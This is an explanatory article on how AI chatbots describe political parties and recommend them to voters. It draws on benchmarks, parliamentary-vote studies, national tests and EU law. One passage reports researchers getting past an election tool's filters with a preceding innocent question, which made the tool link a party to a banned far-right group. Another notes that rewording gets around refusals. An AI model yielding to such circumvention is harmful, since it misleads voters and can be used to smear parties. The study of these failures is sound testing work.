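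As with the difference index, chance alone produces a spread. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time about each of seven parties, and the auditor checks 38 independent answers per party, one for each Wahl-O-Mat statement, the highest and lowest party accuracy scores will still differ by about nine percentage points on average.

### Testing answers on controlled evidence

The most detailed test of this kind is the *Polistemics* benchmark, which Peters and colleagues published in July 2026. It covers the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands and uses the reasons parties gave for their positions in Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer. For each of 485 combinations of party and statement, a language model rewrote the party's reasons as a passage of four to six sentences that opens with the party's position.

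The researchers then asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash for the party's position and supplied evidence in one of six conditions. The scores are for Germany, averaged across the three models.

| Condition | Evidence the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The party's passage | 97% |
| Noisy | The passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | within 1 point of baseline |
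| Counterfactual | The opposite position, taken from a distant party and presented as this party's own | within 1 point of baseline |
| Absent | Nothing | 86% |
| Vague | The passage, rewritten to obscure the position | 85% |
| Contradictory | The passage and an opposing one, both presented as this party's | 80% |

Three smaller models judged each answer by replying yes or no to a list of questions, and the majority decided. The questions cover whether the answer is faithful to the evidence, impartial, and as certain as the evidence allows. A definite answer therefore passes when the evidence is clear but fails when the evidence is vague.

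Claude scored 91.8% overall, GPT 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%. Each score is a geometric mean across the conditions, so it drops if the model does badly in one of them. The formula has no similar penalty for doing badly with one party.

When given no evidence, GPT declined to state a position every time and scored perfectly. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Some users would prefer a probably correct answer with a warning to no answer, so this failure is less serious than inventing a policy. The risk grows as parties change their positions after a model's training ends.

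The models handled unclear evidence worse. When the passage was vague, they pointed out its limits only 61% of the time, and about a quarter of the answers added claims not found in it. When two German passages contradicted each other, GPT and Qwen often adopted whichever came first. Claude mentioned both but did not fully describe either.

### Which parties the models served worse

With clear evidence, the German parties' scores ranged only from 94% to 99%. The gaps grew when the evidence was poor. The average spread was 4.7 points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen, so GPT was the most even-handed, although Claude had the highest overall score.

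The largest gap was for Die Linke, which scored 28 points below the other parties when Qwen had no evidence. Qwen answered from memory much more often for Die Linke than for its rivals, probably because it had learned more about the party. A low score in this condition therefore shows that Qwen relied more on memory, not necessarily that users got worse information about Die Linke.

With BSW, by contrast, models rarely answered from memory, but when the evidence was contradictory they tended to blend the two positions into one that the party had never held. The same happened with BBB, a young Dutch farmers' party. Peters and colleagues suggest that models with little stored knowledge of a party may fail to detect that something is wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also handled contradictory evidence poorly for the CDU/CSU, about which they presumably have plenty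 of stored knowledge. The BSW figures are also the least certain, because the party gave reasons for only 17 of the 38 statements.

In the Dutch test, the models ranked in the same order, with higher scores and smaller gaps between parties. Qwen again relied on memory more for some parties than for others, this time the left-wing SP and the far-right PVV.

Besides the seven German parties, the benchmark covers eight of the fifteen parties that won seats in the Dutch election. The stated cutoff is more than five seats or more than 3% of the vote, but the list doesn't quite follow it. The far-right Forum voor Democratie won seven seats and is missing, while the SP won three and is included. More importantly, a narrow spread among seven large and medium-sized German parties is weak evidence that a chatbot would describe the SSW equally well.

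### Softened language

The models scored 98% on impartiality overall. They scored lowest on avoiding toning down a party's language, for example by turning "categorically rejects" into "has concerns about". GPT did this most in the German test. The models toned down the AfD's language most and the SPD's least, which suggests that they write in a mild register close to the SPD's.

Softening party programmes makes the parties look more alike, which hurts those that campaign on being different. But the AfD's opponents could reasonably complain that a milder version of its programme makes the party look more moderate than it is, so it isn't obvious whom softening helps.

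This result is harder to interpret because the evidence had been rewritten. Rewriting roughly doubled the frequency of words such as "massive" and "radical" in the German texts, from 0.46 to 0.95 per 100 tokens (words or punctuation marks), so a model that removed some of them may have ended up closer to what the party originally wrote. However, the passages that rewriting had lengthened most were no more likely to fail on softening, and the differences between parties remained when Peters and colleagues compared passages with similar amounts of added text. The judges also disagreed more about softening than about other aspects of impartiality, with all three giving the same verdict in only 76% of cases. The comparison between parties is therefore more reliable than the overall rate.

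To test whether the party's name was responsible, the researchers replaced it with a label such as "Party A" and changed nothing else. GPT then softened the German parties' language less, and the AfD's score improved the most, so the name caused at least part of the softening. Asking for answers in English instead of German also narrowed the gaps.

Hiding the names made little other difference when the evidence was clear. When the evidence was vague, hiding them slightly raised most parties' scores but clearly lowered BSW's with GPT and Qwen. The Dutch test did not reproduce the effect of names on softening, so the evidence for that effect comes from one country and mainly from one model.

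### Attaching a party's name to a motion

A larger test of party names uses real parliamentary votes. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected motions from three parliaments:

| Country | Motions | Parties | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 15 | 2022–2024 |
| Norway | 10,584 | 9 | 2018–2024 |
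| Spain | 2,480 | 10 | 2016–2025 |

They told each model to vote for or against a motion, once without saying who had proposed it and once for every party in that parliament. Models could also abstain on the Spanish motions. The text of the motion stayed the same, so a consistent change in the vote must come from the name. For a simple choice between for and against, their Entity Bias Index for party i is:

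Eᵢ = 100% × (motions that gain the model's support − motions that lose it) / all motions

If a party's name costs 80 motions out of 1,000 the model's support and gains it for 30, the index is −5%.

The names of right-wing parties reduced support for motions most consistently, including the VVD and PVV in the Netherlands, Høyre and the Progress Party in Norway, and the PP and Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. Increases in support were weaker and less consistent, and they did not always follow ideology. Llama 2 7B, for example, became more supportive of motions from all the Spanish parties.

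Judging whether a model treats parties evenly requires comparing the index across parties. Attaching almost any Norwegian party's name to a motion made Mistral 7B less willing to support it. If the drop were the same for every party, the model would be treating them alike. The index can also hide changes, because a party name that adds support for 80 motions and removes it for another 80 scores zero.

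The proposer's name can be useful information when a model votes on a motion. Chen and colleagues gave the models only the part of each motion that asks for action, and a request to "review asylum policy" means something different coming from the PVV than from the Greens. But a chatbot that explains a motion to a citizen should not judge it less favorably because of who wrote it. The study's bigger weaknesses are that its models are old, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini the only ones from OpenAI, and that chatbot users rarely ask for a one-word vote.

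Party names also affect how models label political statements. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos, showing each statement without a party name and with each of four party names. The models labelled each statement's view of immigration as positive, negative or neutral. Adding the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points and the Social Democrats' name raised it by 6.7, while the name of the far-right FPÖ lowered it by 15.9.

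In an earlier experiment, people did the same task, and only the names of the Greens and the FPÖ changed their judgements. The names of the two centrist parties also changed the models' judgements, and party names had a stronger effect overall on the models than on people. A chatbot that summarises a manifesto could make the same mistake and treat a neutral sentence from the FPÖ as hostile because it associates the party with hostility.

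*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) extends this design to posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. A model judges each post four times, once with no author named and once with each leader named as the author. The analysis includes only posts with all four judgements, so every comparison is between identical texts.

### Some parties' texts are harder for models

Models can also treat parties unequally when no party is named. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, had five models translate 23,386 sentences from 2011 European Parliament debates between 21 languages, for a total of 420 language pairs. They scored the results against the official translations. Because scores in different languages aren't comparable, they ranked the eight political groups within each pair, giving the worst group 0 points and the best 7. If no group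 had an advantage, each would average 3.5.

In a follow-up, Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well models predict each group's texts:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t))

P(t) is the probability the model assigns to text t, and L is the text's length in tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower values mean better prediction. The table combines the two studies' results for Llama 3.1 70B, using a translation measure called COMET.

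| Group | Translation points (0–7) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 5.81 | 20.4 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 5.47 | 20.4 |
| ALDE (liberal) | 5.16 | 23.8 |
| ECR (conservative) | 4.32 | 24.9 |
| EFD (Eurosceptic right) | 3.44 | 20.5 |
| Members without a group | 2.40 | 25.2 |
| Greens/EFA | 1.06 | 24.4 |
| GUE/NGL (radical left) | 0.34 | 22.7 |

The model translated texts from the two largest groups best and those from the radical left worst, so the pattern isn't a simple lean to the left or right. A test comparing only the centre-left and centre-right would have found almost no difference. Groups whose texts are easier to predict also tend to get better translations, but the relationship is loose. The EFD's sentences were about as predictable as the EPP's but got much worse translations.

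The ranking makes the differences look larger than they are, because a group can come last in nearly every language pair by a small margin each time. On another measure, which counts words and phrases shared with the official translation, one of the models' translations into English scored 39.8 out of 100 for the radical left and 41.6 for the S&D. No human readers checked whether such a margin changes what a voter would understand.

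The follow-up also covers party manifestos in ten languages. Nationalist and radical right parties averaged 0.4 to 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is even, while social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3. Results were nearly the same before and after developers trained the models to follow instructions, which suggests that the differences come from the original training data. If so, telling a chatbot to be fair will do little to reduce them.

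Lerner and Yvon describe the radical-left Bloco de Esquerda and the far-right Chega as the hardest Portuguese parties to predict, but their figures are more mixed. Chega's manifestos were the hardest for all the models. For parliamentary speeches, however, the green-left Livre and the conservative CDS were about as hard as Chega, and the Communists were among the easiest.

Equal perplexity is a doubtful standard of fairness, since a party that uses new or unusual language will be harder to predict even for a perfectly fair model. The translation results matter more because a poor translation misrepresents the speaker, no matter how unusual the wording was.

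### Errors in German election tools

Voters are most exposed to these problems when they use a tool that promises neutral information. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) tested two such tools, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, before the February 2025 election. Both tools search party manifestos and use a language model to write the answer. The researchers asked about five parties' positions on all 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, wording each question two ways, and compared the answers with what the parties had told Wahl-O-Mat.

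Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the party's own in 25% of cases and WAHLWEISE's in 54%. In most of Wahl.Chat's deviations, either its answer or the party's was neutral, but 5.5% of all its answers stated the opposite of the party's position. For example, one answer said that the FDP might oppose new heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels, when the FDP had agreed that they should remain legal. A WAHLWEISE answer said that the SPD, the chancellor's party, did not support further military aid to Ukraine, although the SPD's manifesto included that support.

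Wahl.Chat's deviation rate was highest for the Greens, at 32%, and lowest for the AfD, at 21%. With 76 answers per party, that is about 24 deviations compared with 16, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that these tools were unreliable is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they were unfair to a particular party.

WAHLWEISE's answers depended more on the wording of the question than on the party. The tool often chose "neutral" when the question offered it as an option. When the question asked only whether the party agreed or not, the answer changed from agreement or neutrality to disagreement for 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement. Voters who phrased the same question differently would therefore get different answers about half the time.

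Some of these deviations may not be errors. Dormuth and colleagues counted a WAHLWEISE answer as neutral if the tool replied that it had found no clear position. If the manifesto doesn't address the topic, that reply is accurate, and Peters and colleagues would have scored it as a success. An auditor who compares answers with positions the tool was never given tests the whole product, including its search. This is closer to a voter's experience, but it doesn't show which part failed.

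The most damaging errors came from deliberate attempts to get around WAHLWEISE's filters. After an innocent question about education, the researchers asked which party best represented the values of various extremist groups. The tool linked the FDP to a banned far-right organisation because both were supposedly "liberal and cosmopolitan". Few voters would ask this, but an opponent could, and could then use a screenshot of the answer to embarrass the party.

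The study left out Die Linke and BSW. It covers only a few days in February 2025, and checks later that month failed to reproduce some of the Wahl.Chat results.

### Whether the party's own writing is to blame

A developer accused of treating a party badly can blame the party's manifesto, arguing that if it is vague, evasive or silent on a topic, any honest summary of it will score worse than a summary of a clear manifesto.

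Some evidence supports this reply. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found that two models labelled too many speeches by the Greens and Die Linke as opposing solidarity with migrants. Among the suspect labels the researchers checked, misattribution explained between 85% and 94% of those two parties' cases, and a much smaller share for the CDU/CSU and AfD. The reason may be that politicians who defend migrants often quote the views they are attacking, and a model can mistake the quotation for the speaker's opinion. If so, the error depends on a party's style of argument and would occur even if the model had no information about the speaker's party.

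Standardised evidence removes much of this difference. In *Polistemics*, every passage has a similar length and states the party's position in its first sentence, and nearly all parties respond to the same statements. If one party still scores lower, unclear writing is an unlikely cause. Lerner and Yvon could not rewrite the speeches in their translation study, so they used the parliamentary committee responsible for each debate as a measure of its topic. For Llama 3.1 70B, the speaker's group still had an independent effect in 411 of 420 language pairs on one quality measure and 288 on the other. But committees cover broad areas, so some differences in subject matter probably remain.

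The hidden-name test addresses a different cause. If a party's deviation is dᵢ with its real name and hᵢ with a label such as "Party A", then:

effect of the name = dᵢ − hᵢ

Suppose a party scores 15 points below its rivals when the parties are named and 3 points below them when every name is hidden. The text is the same both times, so the names, not the party's writing, account for 12 points of the gap. The remaining 3 must come from the text, the topic or chance.

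Neither method is perfect. A model may recognise a party without its name, since a passage that calls for leaving the euro points to the AfD. The test then underestimates the effect of the name. Standardising the evidence depends on the rewriter, which in *Polistemics* was Gemini 3 Flash, also one of the three judges. If it rewrote some parties' reasons less faithfully than others, the benchmark could miss the error, because the judges compared answers with the rewritten passages, not the originals. It would take fairly little effort to have people check a sample from each party against its original text.

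Even if a party's writing causes the gap, the developer is sometimes still responsible. When a party has avoided taking a position, a chatbot should say so, and it treats parties alike if it does this equally reliably for all of them. But when a party has stated its position clearly in unfamiliar words, or while quoting an opponent, the mistake is the model's, because a party shouldn't have to write like the social democrats for a chatbot to describe it correctly.

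## Recommending a party to a voter

When a user says what they want and asks which party fits, the neutral recommendation is the party whose positions come closest, even if it is small. For someone who wants more social spending, less immigration and a strong climate policy, the closest match may be a party that won 4% of the vote. Rules about visibility are the wrong standard here, because recommending parties in proportion to their size would give most users the wrong one.

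An audit should compare each party's share of recommendations with the share of users whom it matches best. If 30% of the people who ask are closest to the SPD, the SPD should get 30% of the recommendations, regardless of its result at the last election. Lopsided totals alone are therefore not evidence of bias. An auditor first needs a formula for working out each voter's best match.

### Matching one voter by hand

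The usual formula measures how far the voter is from each party on each issue and gives more weight to the issues the voter cares about:

distanceⱼ = w₁|x₁ − z₁ⱼ| + w₂|x₂ − z₂ⱼ| + … + wₙ|xₙ − zₙⱼ|

Here x₁ is the voter's position on the first issue, z₁ⱼ is party j's position on it, and w₁ is its importance (salience) to the voter. The best match is the party with the smallest distance. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) uses this formula with a minus sign in front, so that perfect agreement scores 0 and everything else is negative. The paper describes Wahl-O-Mat as working similarly.

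The example below has an invented voter and three invented parties. Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5.

| Issue | Voter | Importance | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes (1 = more services, 11 = lower taxes) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Immigration (1 = make easier, 11 = restrict) | 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Climate (1 = climate first, 11 = growth first) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

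- Party A: 5×4 + 2×0 + 3×3 = 29
- Party B: 5×0 + 2×5 + 3×2 = 16
- Party C: 5×1 + 2×1 + 3×2 = 13

Party C is the best match, although it doesn't share the voter's exact position on any issue. Party A does share the voter's exact position on immigration, but the voter cares least about that issue. The calculation doesn't use the parties' sizes.

Small changes can reverse this result, however. If the voter rates immigration 1 instead of 2, party B wins by 11 to 12. If the designer also squares each gap before weighting it, party C wins again, by 18 to 37. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research that found the same problem in real data from the Swiss application Smartvote. Small choices about the distance measure, weights and questions substantially changed the recommendations. Candidates can also misreport their positions. *Hidden Distances* (2026) deals with another design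 choice, how to space the answer scale, such as whether the step from "neutral" to "agree" counts as much as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

"Best match" therefore means best under a particular method. A user who can see the distances will at least notice that distances of 11 and 12 are nearly tied.

Some voters also have good reasons not to choose their closest party. In Germany, for example, that party may fall below the 5% threshold. A chatbot should mention this risk for any party near the threshold, but separately from the match, because including it in the score would make the score depend on party size again. The formula leaves out competence and trust, which many voters care about more than policy.

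### Most Dutch profiles led to two parties

Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested whether chatbots match voters with the party that fits them best. It used statements from two voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build fictional voter profiles that each fitted a particular party. It then gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat and asked for the three most suitable parties.

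The chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). The PVV got about 30% of first choices and GroenLinks-PvdA about 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

Press accounts disagree about the number of profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, give 200 for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for 15 parties. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500. The authority's later summary, in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), gives no total. Either number is large enough that chance can't explain the result. If every party had the same number of profiles, a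 perfect matcher would put those two parties first in 2/15 of cases, or 13%, and the chatbots did so more than four times as often.

The chatbots put the liberal D66 and VVD, the left-wing SP and the animal-rights party PvdD first much less often than they did the two leaders. They almost never put BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the orthodox Protestant SGP or DENK first, even when a profile exactly matched one of those parties.

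The chatbots mostly recommended GroenLinks-PvdA to progressive profiles and the PVV to conservative ones, and they almost never recommended the parties in between. The authority calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect". The chatbots seem to have placed the voter on the correct side and then defaulted to one party there. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that such a party may look like "a safe choice" to a model, and that models can fail to distinguish parties that agree on most issues but not all. As with the Communists in Japan, a left-right audit would miss much of this pattern.

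The authority describes the chatbots' picture of Dutch politics as both polarised and oversimplified, but "oversimplified" fits better. GroenLinks-PvdA is a merger of Greens and social democrats, and the SP, arguably further left on economics, came first much less often. Polls at the time had the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA winning the most seats, so the chatbots may simply have picked the most prominent party on each side. Prominence can't be the whole explanation, though, because the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, and it is a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage.

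A Danish test from February and March 2026 found a similar concentration on a few parties. The researchers created fictional voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's questionnaire, then asked models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to recommend a party for each. According to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

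The three favoured parties are on the left, in the centre and on the right, so the parties the models recommended included one for Danish centrists. When the models answered the questionnaire themselves, their answers were close to the positions of the Social Democrats and The Alternative, neither of which is among the three. A model's own opinions are therefore a poor guide to which party it will recommend. Parties may have different numbers of candidates, so the fairest check would be how often the models, given a candidate's answers, recommended that candidate's own party.

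### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

The Dutch and Danish voters were invented, but Atkinson and Saproza used real ones from a large academic survey conducted after Germany's 2025 election. For each of the 6,022 respondents who said they had voted, they gave Gemini 3 Flash only the person's positions on taxes, immigration and climate, and how important each issue was to that person. They used the same scales as in the worked example above. They asked Gemini to name the party each respondent should vote for.

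For comparison, the researchers applied the distance formula to the same answers, with party positions from a 2024 survey of political scientists. They call this the expert model. Gemini chose the same party as the expert model for just under 70% of the respondents, but its errors were not evenly distributed:

| Party | Gemini's recommendations | Expert model's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| AfD | 29% | 19–20% |
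| Die Linke | under 2% | 5% |

Gemini recommended the AfD to between 540 and 600 more people than the formula did. Most of these people were closest to the CDU/CSU or the FDP. Die Linke lost at least three in five of its expected recommendations, mostly to the SPD. Gemini also rarely recommended BSW, and it recommended the AfD to many of the voters closest to BSW.

As in the Netherlands, most errors stayed within the correct left or right bloc. The main exception was a sizeable group of voters whom Gemini moved from the SPD to the CDU/CSU.

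Atkinson and Saproza suggest several causes. Gemini may have been trained on more text about the AfD than about Die Linke or BSW. It may also rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would make it more likely to recommend the AfD to voters who favour restricting immigration.

Another possibility is that Gemini used a directional rule, which favours the party furthest from the midpoint on the voter's side. On a scale from 1 to 11 the midpoint is 6, so a voter at 8 is 2 points above it. The rule multiplies this distance by the party's distance from the midpoint. A party at 8 scores 2 × 2 = 4 and a party at 11 scores 2 × 5 = 10, so the party at 11 wins even though the party at 8 agrees with the voter exactly.

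This would explain the extra AfD recommendations. But it should also have shifted recommendations for left-wing voters from the SPD to Die Linke, and the opposite happened. The amount of text written about each party better explains the results on the left, since far more has been written about the SPD than about Die Linke. It explains less on the right, where the CDU/CSU is also well known, so the two shifts may have different causes.

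In a second run, 85% of the respondents got the same party as in the first. The parties' totals were nearly identical, so the lean towards the AfD wasn't due to chance. But a voter who asked again would have a roughly one-in-seven chance of getting a different party, whereas a voting advice application gives the same result every time.

### Would voters have been better off?

For just over half of the respondents, the party Gemini recommended was closer to their views than the party they had voted for. For just over a third it was the same party, and for about 12% it was further away. The average gain was 7.84 on the weighted scale, or about one and a half points on an issue of the highest importance.

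These gains are partly built into the method. The researchers measure the match on the same three issues that Gemini saw, while the respondents had based their votes on everything they cared about. Nobody could get a worse match by following the expert model, because the formula defines the best party. A chatbot that agrees with the formula two-thirds of the time will therefore appear to help even people who had good reasons for their vote.

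Voters for Die Linke and BSW gained the most, about 9.5 and 10 points more, respectively, than CDU/CSU voters with similar backgrounds. The three issues did not include rents, a major theme for Die Linke, or arms deliveries to Ukraine, a major theme for BSW. Many of these voters may have matched their party well on questions the study left out. Atkinson and Saproza call the measure an initial test and accept that dozens of other criteria could matter.

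The predicted gain was 43% higher for the least politically interested people than for the most interested, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. But voting advice applications mainly attract young, educated and politically interested people, who need the help least. Chatbots could reach the others, since many people already use them for other purposes.

The set-up also differs from a real conversation. The researchers uploaded the respondents in files of 20, because prompting Gemini separately for each one would have taken too long. Batching could have lowered the agreement, since a model that handles 20 people at once may process each one less thoroughly or let one answer affect the next. But the numerical ratings probably made the task easier, and real users rarely rate their views from 1 to 11. The prompt also required Gemini to reply with only one party name,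 so it could not report a tie or decline to answer. The study covers only one model, and other chatbots may favour different parties.

### How often chatbots pick a party in Spain

Developers can avoid bad matches by having their chatbots recommend no party, and several appear to be trying to do so. The most detailed evidence comes from the Spanish study, in which the Open University of Catalonia and the firm Science4Insights examined 1,464 answers from six assistants before the general election of 29 November 2026. The researchers based their questions on the concerns Spaniards name in official surveys, according to Catalan News.

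Of the answers, 10.2% directly recommended a party. Another 7.7% listed several parties, sorted by what the user might care about. The remaining 82.2% described the parties without favouring any, named none, or were refusals.

| Assistant | Answers that directly recommended a party |
|---|---|
| Grok | 40.6% |
| ChatGPT | 14.3% |
| Google AI Mode and AI Overview | under 3% |
| Claude and Gemini | under 1% |

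Each assistant answered 244 questions, and Grok and ChatGPT together produced about 134 of the 149 answers that recommended a party. Since January, Grok's recommendation rate has risen five percentage points, while ChatGPT's has fallen by about two-thirds. ChatGPT was the most likely to sort parties by priority, doing so in 20% of its answers. Cristina Aced, one of the researchers, points out that this can still guide a voter's decision.

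The Socialists received the most recommendations, followed by Sumar with 16.1%, the conservative People's Party with 15.7%, the far-right Vox with 10.4% and the left-wing Podemos with 7.5%. ChatGPT recommended the Socialists nearly half the time, while Grok recommended them and the People's Party about 20% of the time each. Ferran Lalueza, another of the researchers, saw a "clear progressive bias" in January's results and says the People's Party and Vox have gained ground since.

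Typical questions were "which party handles immigration best?" and "which party has the most solid approach to housing?" Such questions contain no information about what the user wants, so no party is the correct match, and an even split of recommendations wouldn't be neutral either. Claude's usual reply, that the answer depends on ideological criteria, is right here. The study is good evidence of how readily each assistant takes a side, but not of how well it matches voters to parties. A chatbot that declines these questions might still answer someone who describes their views. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried would usually name a party when pressed.

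### Declining, or advising by a published method

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has called on chatbot providers to prevent people from using their systems for voting advice. It says the measures providers had already announced often don't work. Van der Burgt compares requests for voting advice with requests for help with improvised weapons, which chatbots already refuse.

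The authority's best argument is that nobody can check the advice. Neither the user nor a journalist can find out why a chatbot recommended the PVV, and a voter whose views are closest to the CDA's has no reason to suspect an error. A widely used chatbot with a consistent lean could also misdirect far more people than a biased newspaper column, because each user gets what looks like a personal result.

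However, the comparison with weapons is weak, because the German state itself helps voters find a matching party through Wahl-O-Mat. The problem with the chatbots' advice is its hidden and unreliable method, which a developer could replace.

Declining also has drawbacks. The people who would gain most from a good match are the least likely to look for a voting advice application. Users can also easily get around a refusal, as the Los Angeles voter did by rewording her request. A policy of declining may then lead to the worst outcome, in which persistent users still get advice that nobody has tested.

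A chatbot could instead use a published method:

1. The developer takes a list of statements and the parties' own answers to them from an existing voting advice application.
2. The chatbot goes through the statements with the user, explains unfamiliar terms and records a position and an importance for each.
3. The user sees these numbers and corrects any that are wrong.
4. Ordinary software applies the formula and shows every party's distance, including near ties.

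The language model would never choose the party. It would mainly influence the result in step 2, where it turns a remark like "I can barely afford my rent" into a number that the user can check.

The explanations in step 2 could improve on a questionnaire. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that someone who doesn't understand ten of Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements ends up clicking at random. In his research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) tested a purpose-built bot that looks up information before it answers. Users learned more about the parties' positions but didn't change their opinions of the parties, which is encouraging for a tool meant to inform people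 without persuading them.

Explanations can be wrong, as when German election tools misreported party positions. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a more cautious Dutch chatbot that gives only answers researchers have written. Someone has checked each answer, but the chatbot can't respond to every question.

Publishing a matching method does not make it neutral, because its design can still change which party ranks first, as in the worked example. Atkinson and Saproza see it as an advantage that chatbots let users raise their own issues, which a fixed list prevents. But matching requires comparable positions from every party, and these usually exist only for the issues on a list. A chatbot could discuss the user's other concerns without including them in the score.

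The method also works only where someone has collected the parties' positions. Nobody has done this for many local elections, and a chatbot would do better in those cases to describe the parties without ranking them. The same applies when users ask which party is best without stating any preference. When a user has stated their views and the data exist, a published match is more useful than a refusal and no less fair to the parties. Until a chatbot can run such a match, the Dutch authority's advice to decline is sound, because its test shows what happens when chatbots recommend parties without one.

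### What EU law requires

Two EU laws bear on voting advice, and neither tells a chatbot how to match voters with parties.

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if their intended use is to influence how people vote. Providers of such systems must manage risks, document how they work, arrange human oversight and ensure accuracy. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argues that AI systems that give voting advice should meet these requirements.

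Whether the provision applies depends largely on the word "intended". A site like keus.nl exists to advise voters, so the provision more plausibly covers it, although its maker could reply that the site was meant to inform people, not influence them. A general chatbot's provider can say that voting advice is not an intended use, and a policy of declining to give it supports that claim. The law may therefore give providers another reason to decline instead of building a better method.

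The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the act. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens put the proposed delay at one to one and a half years and criticised it for prolonging the uncertainty. With a delay that long, the duties would come too late for the Dutch provincial elections of March 2027.

The act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to society. According to Bikker and Heerma, the Dutch interior minister told parliament in March 2026 that providers are responsible for preventing bias and distortion, and that the EU's AI Office already supervises them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules. Whether sending most left-wing voters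 to one party counts as a systemic risk is untested. In the meantime the minister has relied on talks with the companies, which he began partly because of the October 2025 test.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections. This applies to Google Search, which includes AI Overview, and to X, which includes Grok. The duties apply to a stand-alone chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine.

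National authorities can do little to enforce those duties, but courts can sometimes help. When the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom objected to how Facebook and Instagram select posts, the Dutch regulators had no power to act, because Meta has its European base in Ireland. The group sued in the Netherlands instead and won. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that the court ordered Meta to let users switch permanently to a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, with penalties of up to €5 million. A party that Grok almost never recommends could also sue. Its case would be harder, because Meta had broken a specific rule about users' choices, while the duty to reduce risks to elections leaves companies much more room to decide how to comply.
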